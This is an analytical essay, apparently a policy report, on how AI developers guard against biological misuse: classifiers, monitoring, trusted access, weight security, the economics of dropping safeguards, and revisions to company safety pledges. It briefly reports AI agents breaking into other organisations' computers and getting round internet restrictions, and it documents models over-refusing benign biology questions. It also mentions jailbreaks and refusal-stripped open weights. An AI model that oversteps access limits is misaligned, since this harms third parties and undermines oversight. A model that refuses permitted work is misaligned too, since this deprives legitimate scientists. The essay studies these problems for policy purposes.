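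Anthropic's new system uses a probe that flags exchanges very broadly and sends them to a second stage for checking. In a month of real traffic, the probe flagged 5.5% of exchanges and the system ended up refusing 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. At 10 million exchanges a day, the system would refuse about 5,000. That is tolerable because users can rephrase their questions, but investigating or banning 5,000 people would not be.

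Reviewing several flagged conversations together can narrow the list further. Anthropic tried this with a nuclear weapons classifier that had flagged some harmless discussions of current events. The review correctly cleared them once it included the surrounding conversations. The same classifier caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Both results are reassuring, but dangerous questions may be easier to distinguish from ordinary ones about nuclear weapons than about biology.

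Monitoring also depends on records, and some business customers don't want a developer to keep their data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned system that would store the data needed for safety checks in a cloud that the customer controls. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable 5.1 model with no data retention. Classifiers can still block a dangerous exchange as it happens, but investigators cannot review those customers' past exchanges.

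No developer appears to have published how many dangerous users its monitoring catches. Knowing how many it misses would be even more useful, but a company cannot count those users directly. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring among its members' safeguards but does not report how well it works. It also warns that abuse is hard to define without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research.

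### Trusted access and the security of the weights

The safeguards described so far treat virologists the same as any other user. Under trusted access, the developer checks who a user is, where they work and what they want to do, and lifts some restrictions for those who pass. This lets a developer set strict rules for the public without imposing them on every laboratory. It could also make other safeguards more practical. For example, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter sensitive biology out of a closed model's training data and connect the model to a database of that material for trusted users only.

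Vetting keeps out anonymous users and people with no plausible reason to ask. It is much weaker against a qualified scientist who means harm, or someone who gets hold of such a scientist's account. A sensible developer would therefore keep monitoring vetted users, perhaps more closely than the public. There seem to be no published tests of any company's vetting.

Of these measures, only filtering the training data would still offer protection if the weights were stolen. To prevent theft, a developer limits which employees and computers can reach the weights and watches for attempts to copy them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

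The logic of securing model weights is sound, but it is hard to tell how secure they are. A company can count failed jailbreak attempts, and even pay outsiders to make them, but it has no similar way to show that a well-funded spy agency would fail to steal the weights. It also has good reason not to publish the details of its defences. Outsiders therefore have to take security on trust more than any other part of the case for self-regulation.

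### The burden on legitimate biology

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all user queries, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. If, for example, 1% of queries concern biology and all the wrongful refusals fall on those, biologists would see 5% of their queries refused. The refusals are probably not quite that concentrated, but they do fall more heavily on scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

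Anthropic's later models have had stricter safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so this figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%, but users evidently triggered the safeguards fairly often.

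With Fable 5, a flagged biology question goes to a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that made this happen about 85% less often in the company's own testing. Users with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results should notice the difference. The percentage alone does not show whether the filter became more accurate or more lenient.

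Progress has not been steady either. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a researcher's post on bede.im (September 2026), compared how several models responded to a question about preparing patient samples for genetic sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist rated the best open-weight answer above Opus 5's. With one question and one judge, the test is weak evidence of which model is best at biology, but it does show that a refusal may send a scientist to a model with fewer protections.

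The same researcher complained that Claude's limits were erratic. In a single week, Opus had refused a basic question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. If that is typical, some of the burden on biologists does not improve safety, and a better classifier could reduce it without helping attackers.

When a question really is dangerous in the wrong hands, a better classifier cannot help, because the right response depends on who is asking. Trusted access schemes are meant for these cases, and by late 2026 the leading companies were running or planning several of them.

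OpenAI offers vetted organisations two kinds of access for biology research. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme gives a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have agreements with the company, after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a tier in which vetted organisations can use OpenAI's main models for biology after explaining who they are and what they plan to do.

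OpenAI has a separate scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biological model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that the model would go first to selected business customers. To qualify, an organisation must be doing legitimate research aimed at improving human health, and must have strong security and governance. In May the company added Rosalind Biodefense to give defenders early access to tools that it won't yet give to everyone (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the programme extends access to vetted developers and US government partners who work on pandemic preparedness.

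Anthropic set up a biology access programme with the US government around the release of Fable 5.1 in September. Google DeepMind's plans are less advanced, but it intends to offer trusted access to its Gemini models through its work with Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab, which has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

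These schemes probably ease the trade-off a good deal for a drug company or a large university, which has a biosafety office, a security team and staff to handle the application. They do less for a student, a small laboratory or a scientist in a country where the companies have few partners, since OpenAI's schemes admit organisations and not individuals. The companies could widen access by vetting more people less thoroughly, but that would make it easier for the wrong person to get in. A hospital scientist with one unusual question is also unlikely to wait for an institutional application to be approved before trying another model.

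## What safeguards cost, and why a company may stop paying for them

When a scientist switches to a competitor's model after a refusal, the developer loses some revenue. It also pays to run and test the classifier, and may delay the model's release until the classifier is ready. A company could avoid these costs by dropping its safeguards, and most of the added risk would fall on people outside the company. Whether a company does this depends on how much it would save and how much it stands to lose.

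### What a careful company pays

Computing power is the easiest cost to measure. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that in some of Anthropic's models, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons made up close to 5% of the total cost of inference, the computation that answers users' requests. He said this cut into the company's margins. The newer design that Cunningham and colleagues tested adds about 1%, so the cost should be falling.

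OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives a higher figure for a broader set of checks, with up to 16% of total compute going to safety reasoning in some recent launches. In safety reasoning, a model reads a written policy and works out whether content breaks it. For biology, a small, fast classifier first picks out everything on the subject, and the slower reasoning model then reviews it. The 16% also covers other subjects, such as self-harm, and the output of OpenAI's image and video generators, so biology must account for only part of it. The figure is also a peak, because OpenAI often starts a launch with strict rules and a lot of compute, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks.

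OpenAI also monitors its own AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, during training and internal research. The monitoring uses compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. The monitoring isn't specific to biology, but it shows that a leading company will sometimes spend heavily on safety.

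The revenue lost to false refusals is harder to estimate. A virologist whose question is blocked may rephrase it, apply for trusted access or switch to another provider. One cancelled subscription hardly matters to a large developer, but it would lose much more if a drug company chose another supplier for thousands of employees. Biology is also one of the fields in which AI companies most want to sell.

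Safeguards also take up skilled people's time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what the company will maintain alongside its classifiers: access controls for trusted users, red-teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, research into how attackers operate, and security for the weights. Many of the people who do this work could otherwise be improving the product.

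Delaying a release can cost more than any of these. Suppose a model brings in 100 over the ten months before a rival overtakes it, and serving its users costs 50. A classifier that adds 5% to serving costs reduces profit by 2.5 over the whole period. Releasing the model one month late loses 10 in revenue and saves 5 in serving costs, so it reduces profit by 5, twice as much as the classifier. A company under pressure would therefore probably give up a promise to pause well before it gave up its filters.

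### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei fears that companies may in time "defect and lower their costs by removing classifiers". An example with two companies shows when removing them would make sense. The numbers are invented, except for the classifier's cost, which is based on his figure of 5%.

In this example, two rival companies each have revenue of 100 and spend 50 on serving users. A classifier costs each company 2.5, or 5% of its serving costs. If one company drops its classifier while the other keeps one, it saves 2.5 and takes 3 in revenue from its rival because it refuses fewer questions. The example assumes that serving costs stay the same when those customers move.

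Dropping a classifier also makes an attack more likely, and an attack could hurt both companies through lawsuits, lost trust or a crackdown on the whole industry. Let L be the expected loss to each company when one of them drops its classifier, which is the added chance of an attack multiplied by what that company would lose in an attack. If both companies drop their classifiers, each has an expected loss of 2L.

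With L = 2, a company's profit depends on both companies' choices as follows:

| | Rival keeps its classifier | Rival drops its classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its classifier** | 100 − 50 − 2.5 = 47.5 | 97 − 50 − 2.5 − 2 = 42.5 |
| **Company drops its classifier** | 103 − 50 − 2 = 51 | 100 − 50 − 4 = 46 |

The company and its rival face the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei fears. Each earns 3.5 more by dropping its classifier, whatever the other does, so both drop theirs. Each then earns 46, when it would have earned 47.5 if both had kept them.

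The companies face a prisoner's dilemma only when L is between 1.25 and 5.5. Dropping the classifier saves a company 2.5 in computing and is worth 3 in customers, whether it is winning its rival's customers or keeping its own, so dropping it is profitable as long as L is below 5.5. If both companies drop their classifiers, each saves 2.5 but loses 2L, so both are worse off only if L is above 1.25. When L is above 5.5, even a company that cares only about profit would keep its classifier, whether or not its rival has dropped one.

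If L is below 1.25, each company earns more when both drop their classifiers, so they face no dilemma. Both would willingly drop them, and only the public would lose. Amodei describes the problem both as a prisoner's dilemma and as one of "negative externalities", meaning harms to people outside the transaction. He treats these as much the same, but they need different remedies. An industry standard with outside checks might be enough for companies in a prisoner's dilemma, because they want an agreement that binds all of them. If L is very low, the companies don't want such an agreement, and somebody else would have to impose the safeguards.

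The externality is likely to be far larger than any figure in the table. Suppose each removal also causes an expected loss of 100 to everyone outside the two companies. Saving 2.5 in computing costs would not justify that loss to society, but the loss does not affect either company's profit.

Adding companies makes an agreement more valuable to them but does not make any single company more careful. Suppose there are ten companies, and each one that drops its classifier costs every company L. If all ten drop their classifiers, they are all worse off when L exceeds 0.25, but a single company still gains by dropping its own until L reaches 5.5.

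The example leaves out motives other than profit. Amodei says Anthropic pays for its classifiers because it feels this is the right thing to do, and he may well mean it. A company run by people with that motive will keep a safeguard at a lower L than the example implies. But the public would then rely on the character of whoever runs each company, and on investors' willingness to let them spend the money.

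### What could make keeping a safeguard pay

A company can lose no more than it is worth, so fear of ruin gives it only a limited reason to keep its safeguards. Suppose one of the companies in the example is worth 1,000, or ten years' revenue. If dropping its classifier adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that destroys the company, L is 1, whether the attack kills thousands of people or millions. For L to reach 5.5, the added chance would have to be about one in 180. Legal liability can raise the company's loss from an attack only up to what the company is worth, and only if a court could trace the attack to its model.

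Nobody can estimate these chances well. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not establish whether access to models helped novices at all, so an executive who wants to believe the added risk is tiny will find little evidence against it. The evidence doesn't rule out a larger risk either, and Anthropic and OpenAI have so far treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution.

A missing safeguard can damage a company's reputation before any attack occurs, because a newspaper can discover and report it. This probably matters most to companies that advertise themselves as careful, since they have more trust to lose.

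Large business customers can make a company more willing to have safeguards while making those safeguards weaker in practice. A bank or a hospital may prefer a supplier that is unlikely to appear in a news story about bioterrorism. But a biotechnology company wants its questions answered, and some businesses don't want a developer to store the records that monitoring depends on.

Fear of a crackdown works differently because new rules would also harm companies that had done nothing wrong. A careful company therefore has good reason to want its rivals restrained, but the fear does much less to restrain a careless company, which considers only its own share of the damage. In the example, the careless company ignores the loss of 2 it causes its rival.

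Companies also compete year after year, which may help more than the simple example suggests. A company that drops its classifier alone gains 3.5 in the first year. If the rival then drops its own, both earn 1.5 a year less than they would with both classifiers in place. That loss cancels the first company's gain in less than two and a half years, so a patient company would do better to keep its classifier on.

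That threat only works if the rival notices that a safeguard is gone. Price cuts are public, but rivals can't directly see a classifier, so a company that removed one could simply appear to have a more helpful model. The threat is also ugly, because the rival would be punishing a competitor by exposing everyone else to more danger.

Cheaper classifiers reduce the temptation to drop them. If a classifier adds 1% to serving costs instead of 5%, a company saves only 0.5 by dropping it, and keeping it pays once L is above 3.5. With L at 2, both companies would still drop their classifiers because 3 in customer revenue is at stake. If a more accurate classifier also reduced that revenue to 1, keeping it would pay once L was above 1.5, and at L = 2 both companies would keep theirs. Reducing false refusals could therefore do as much for biosecurity as saving compute.

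Companies can share such improvements. Amodei suggests sharing advances in efficient classifiers, and OpenAI has released two safety reasoning models that anyone may download, alter and use. With these models, a developer with little money can write its own policy and apply it without training a classifier. This makes safeguards cheaper to adopt, but the models are slow and need a lot of compute, so the developer still has to pay to run them. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still perform better.

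### What became of the promises to the White House

The companies' July 2023 commitments are an early test of how they act when nobody can punish them. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported patchy compliance. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed developers' safety work for AI Lab Watch, said most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly.

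The companies had promised to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but the promise was so vague that a reward scheme could arguably meet it while excluding many problems with the models themselves. Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward schemes that excluded jailbreaks, which are among the faults that matter most for biological misuse.

Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed the companies more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

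The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, while Apple, which signed the commitments a year after the first companies, scored 13.3%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed their models for every danger the commitments listed, including biological ones. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may do more than it discloses. It has a plausible reason for not disclosing how it protects its weights. Some signers mostly don't develop models, so a commitment to protect weights made little sense for them. The low average is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their commitments, and much better evidence that the public could not tell whether they had, since the White House had set up no way to monitor compliance.

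The scores fit the theory fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note the market already rewards. Far fewer showed that they had done things that cost money and that customers never see. The study could not show what the companies would have done without the promises, so it does not establish that the promises achieved nothing. The researchers recommend that future commitments include reports that would make this clearer.

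### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise than the ones it gave the White House. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic would have to stop training or deploying such models if it could not finish the safeguards in time.

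Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy itself argues more fully that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, a category that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

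The company also said that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for a future race that it expected to lose if it stopped. This partly supports Amodei's theory, because the company gave up a costly promise that it expected others not to match. But that reason is also convenient for a company that makes money from new models, and outsiders cannot tell how much the money mattered.

Anthropic's second reason had more to do with honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or a complete stop, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accept this argument. They were unhappy with the change at first, but came to think it better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it would not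 fulfil. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy's text had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is true, but the exception became broader. According to Williams and Freund, the first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was binding. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get that impression.

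The change to the pledge was the largest of several. Anthropic publishes a list of its revisions, which makes the others easy to trace:

| Date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model | After six months of improvements |
| May 2025 | Security for the weights need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state |
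| February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the full reports on risk | At least 200 employees see them |

Anthropic gave a reason for each revision. It found that assessments every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It justified the change on insiders by arguing that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That may be right, but Anthropic was not a neutral judge of what the security standard needed to include, because it made the change in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet the standard.

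Not every revision weakened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In these reports, which are also new, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Williams and Freund consider this a real gain in openness, though Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

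### What Anthropic still promises for biology

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its biological classifiers are in the first category. For models able to help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the protections it introduced in 2025, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Its chief executive warns of a prisoner's dilemma, but the company has committed to keeping its classifiers even if every other company drops theirs.

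The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends is much wider for models that could help develop new weapons. The company recommends that every developer make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak its model, and that it secure the weights against very capable thieves. Anthropic itself promises only to keep its protections at least as strong as the existing ones, extend them to more uses of the model, and give governments policy advice on the most worrying threats. Mythos 5 came close to the threshold for such models in June 2026, so the difference could soon matter.

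Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are containing the risk. The second promise resembles the strategy of the patient company in the example, which keeps its safeguards as long as its rival does. It has the same weakness, because Anthropic expects that it will often be unable to tell what its competitors are doing.

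Both promises apply only to what the policy calls "highly capable" models. Williams and Freund explain that such a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. A model could become dangerous in biology well before it met that description, and these promises would not then oblige Anthropic to wait. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but this statement of intent is much weaker than the pledge it replaced.

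This is hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic signed at Seoul in 2024. Anthropic promised that, in the extreme, it would stop if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, and it made no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could argue that it still complies, since each company sets its own thresholds, but a reader who took the promise at its plain meaning would have reason to feel misled.

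### The same condition at other companies

Other companies' policies also make safeguards depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its measures might protect society only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection.

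Meta's 2025 framework did something similar by reserving its most serious category for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. As other companies' models improve, fewer models can be uniquely dangerous, so Meta can comply more easily without making its models any safer.

None of these clauses withdrew a safeguard, but if one developer cuts its protections, the clauses in other developers' policies may allow them to do the same. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund also worry that some may use its change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports that came with it.

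Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI's chief scientist has argued against any laboratory scaling its models at maximum speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It is easy for them to call for everyone to slow down, but they are also the people best placed to know how strong the pressure to keep going is.

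### What companies have kept paying for

Companies sometimes accept the cost of safeguards alone, so the theory is too strong if it rules this out. Anthropic added biological classifiers in 2025 as a precaution, and OpenAI soon followed with stronger safeguards. Both have kept their protections on later models, and Anthropic has extended some of its own to a wider range of biology, which has drawn more complaints from scientists. The companies would hardly have done this if they had expected to lose heavily by going first.

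OpenAI and Anthropic have also voluntarily paused some training without waiting for all their rivals to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in *Path to Astra* it said it had kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until late that month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again in September.

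However, the pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own agents had broken into other organisations' computers or got round restrictions on internet access, and were not about biology. Failures of that kind are public and embarrassing, and outsiders can trace them to a particular company. In the example's terms, L was suddenly high, and the companies acted accordingly. A weak biological safeguard may give no such warning before somebody exploits it, so the pauses are only modest evidence of how a company would respond to one.

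A pause may also set a developer back less than it seems. A developer that stops one kind of training can use the same chips for other work. OpenAI seems to have done this, since The Next Web describes its computing power as having "moved rather than stopped". The company would still lose time on the paused model, but pausing one activity for two weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping for as long as the safeguards took, as Anthropic had once pledged to do.

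So far, companies seem to keep the cheaper promises and rewrite the expensive ones. Classifiers cost a few per cent of the computing bill, and the leading companies have kept theirs. An open-ended pause, or security against the best-equipped thieves, could make a company lose its position in the market, and Anthropic now makes both largely conditional on what others do. This is somewhat reassuring about classifiers, but less so about the higher threshold, where the necessary safeguards would be stronger and more expensive.

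Amodei's essay does not establish whether any company has already removed a biological classifier. He says companies may remove them over time, but he accuses none of having done so. He does say that some companies had never installed one. The essay is not a survey of the industry, and a company that removed its classifier would have no obvious reason to announce it.

A company under pressure could keep its classifier but raise the score at which it blocks an exchange. The company would then refuse fewer biologists and lose fewer customers, and could still truthfully say it had a classifier. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a change from a real improvement, as they do with Anthropic's August update to Fable 5.

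## Which developers lag behind, and why

A developer lags behind if it has no biological safeguards, or if its safeguards are weaker or came later than those of the most careful developers of comparable models, currently Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Meta also test for biological danger but disclose less about their filters. xAI discloses even less, and Mistral and the Chinese developers have published very little. Amodei says that some companies never installed a biological classifier, but he doesn't name them, and they are hard to identify because a company that publishes nothing about its safeguards may still have some.

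### What each developer has disclosed

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It leaves out Moonshot and Tencent, so the entries for those two rest mostly on news reports. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested a Chinese model directly. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) compares what four companies had said about their filters by August 2025.

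The table combines these with newer company reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. "None found" describes the public record, not what a company does in private.

| Developer | Biological tests published | Classifiers stated | Outside testing in biology | Weights | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Many, including expert red-teaming | Yes, with detailed results | None listed for Claude Opus 4.7; outsiders have attacked the classifiers | Closed | October 2026 |
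| OpenAI | Many, with numerical cutoffs | Yes | SecureBio and CAISI, on GPT-5.5 | Closed, with some open models | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Several, including expert-designed scenarios | Yes, with few details | Outside firms, on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed, with some open models | June 2026 |
| Meta | Several, on Muse Spark | Safeguards stated, type unclear | SecureBio and three other firms | Some open, some closed | June 2026 |
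| xAI | Several | "Filters", with few details | None found | Closed, with some open models | April 2026 |
| Mistral | None found | None found | None found | Mostly open | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | None found before release | Open | June 2026 |
| Moonshot | None found | None found | A security firm's jailbreak, after release | Open | November 2026 |
| Z.ai | Testing claimed, no details | None found | None before release; CAISI afterwards | Open | July 2026 |
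| Alibaba | None found | None found | None found | Newest flagship closed, many earlier models open | November 2026 |
| Tencent | Conclusion only, report promised | None found | None found | Open release promised | November 2026 |

The leaders are not ahead on everything. SecureBio and CAISI tested the biological abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Meta brought in four firms to help with biosecurity. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the Future of Life Institute lists only one outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, which looked at hacking and misaligned behaviour. None of the nine companies reported a trial with human participants on the model that the Future of Life Institute assessed, or an independent review of its own tests for dangerous abilities.

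Companies also differ in how much they pay outsiders to find faults. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biological questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new one. xAI's reward scheme excludes the model's behaviour. The institute found no public scheme at Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

A company may barely mention a safeguard it has, or make claims about its safeguards that outsiders can't confirm. When Stein-Perlman made his comparison, Google DeepMind was using classifiers but did not specify in its report that they blocked dangerous answers. xAI said its models refused almost all harmful requests even without its filters, yet Stein-Perlman noted that its model did not refuse direct requests about a nerve agent. He acknowledged that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose, and that they might still work.

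There is too little information about Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba to have that argument. Their silence clearly shows poor disclosure, but it is much weaker evidence that their models have no protection at all. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that most models, open or closed, get some training to steer them away from dangerous subjects.

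### A direct test of an open model

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai had published no results on its safeguards, so CAISI tested the model with a private set of sensitive biological questions.

GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models CAISI tested, and in more detail. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Z.ai therefore seems to have done some useful refusal training, though GLM-5.2 still fell well short of the American models.

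The test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI also downloaded the weights of Z.ai's model and ran them on its own servers, while it tested the American models with the classifiers that customers normally encounter. The comparison still reflects what a malicious user could get, because that user can download the weights too, but it can't show whether Z.ai runs a classifier on its own service.

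The results probably understate how easily people could misuse the model, because someone with the weights can strip out the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its figures as a lower bound.

### What the index's grades measure

In its index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, the best overall grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, although OpenAI's grade appears as a C+ in the index's text. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

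These grades cover far more than biology. The index's 37 indicators include subjects such as user privacy, watermarks, military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. Z.ai and Alibaba finished above xAI overall, but in risk assessment, the part that includes biological tests, both failed while xAI earned a D−. The overall grades therefore probably put these three companies in the wrong order for biological safeguards.

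The institute also campaigns, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Seven outside experts set the grades, which protects somewhat against bias, but two of them run advocacy groups.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Its grades are therefore a better guide to a company's openness than to how hard it would be to get dangerous biological help from the company's model.

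### A business built on open weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, its classifier covers only people who use the model through the developer's own service. Users routinely publish versions of open models altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. A search for one common label for these versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, finds more than 8,000.

Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News, and it banned and reported the accounts. If someone used a Mistral or DeepSeek model this way on their own computer, the developer could not detect, ban or report them.

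A business built on open weights explains the lack of a classifier much better than it explains a lack of biological testing, because a developer can test a model before releasing it in any form. The developer can also filter dangerous biology out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that this protection held up well when they tried to retrain the model.

Releasing weights openly can also be good business. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose between models. In August, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight. A company that agreed to close the weights of such a model would give up much of what attracts its customers.

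Mistral gives its own account of the matter in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter to American policymakers dated 24 July 2026. NTV's *Yapay zekada açık kaynak savaşı. Dev teknoloji şirketlerinden ortak bildiri* (2026) lists Mistral among the first signers. The letter had 25 signers at first, according to Ergocun (2026) in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, and eventually more than 70, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI did, although its best models are closed.

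The signers argue that open weights let universities and small companies use advanced AI cheaply, keep their own data, and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that more researchers can examine an open model and find its faults, whereas a few closed models could become single points of failure. "Relying only on closed AI models is not inherently safer," they wrote, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia, Other US Tech Giants Champion Open Weight AI Models* (2026).

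According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the letter's signers concede that releasing weights carries "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and altered versions are hard to trace. The signers argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

Hugging Face's experience supports them. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, its staff first tried to investigate with American commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked analysis of some of the malicious code. The staff switched to a Chinese open-weight model, which solved the problem.

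This argument is weaker in biology. Defenders who find a software flaw can often fix it quickly and send the fix to every user, but after learning about a dangerous pathogen, they still need months to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and then have to persuade people to take it. If attackers and defenders have equally good models, the attackers could therefore benefit more.

Open models have benefits for biologists. They answered the question about patient samples that Claude Opus 5.5 refused, and to study protections such as data filtering, researchers need weights they can retrain. Amodei disputes the wider claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seems "at least as likely". Both sides have money at stake, since he sells closed models and many of the letter's signers sell chips, computing or services that open models need.

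### Less money and fewer specialists

Z.ai is the clearest case of a developer with a small budget. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of its model before release. The explanation that it lacked the money comes from outside the company and is inferred from its accounts.

Limited resources can explain only part of why Z.ai lags behind. Anthropic's expert red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.7 used nine biologists and two chemists, and a company of Z.ai's size could surely pay eleven people for a few weeks. If a serious round of testing cost $1 million, that would be about 1% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Z.ai can also raise money much more easily now, since its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July.

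Running safeguards for years takes more work than one round of tests. The developer needs people who can build classifiers, track new jailbreaks and judge whether a flagged user is a vaccine researcher. The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so staffing also depends on what a developer's leaders choose to pay for.

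### Disbelief in the risk

A company that doesn't believe the danger is real will see safeguards as a waste of money. The institute describes Mistral roughly this way, saying its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them.

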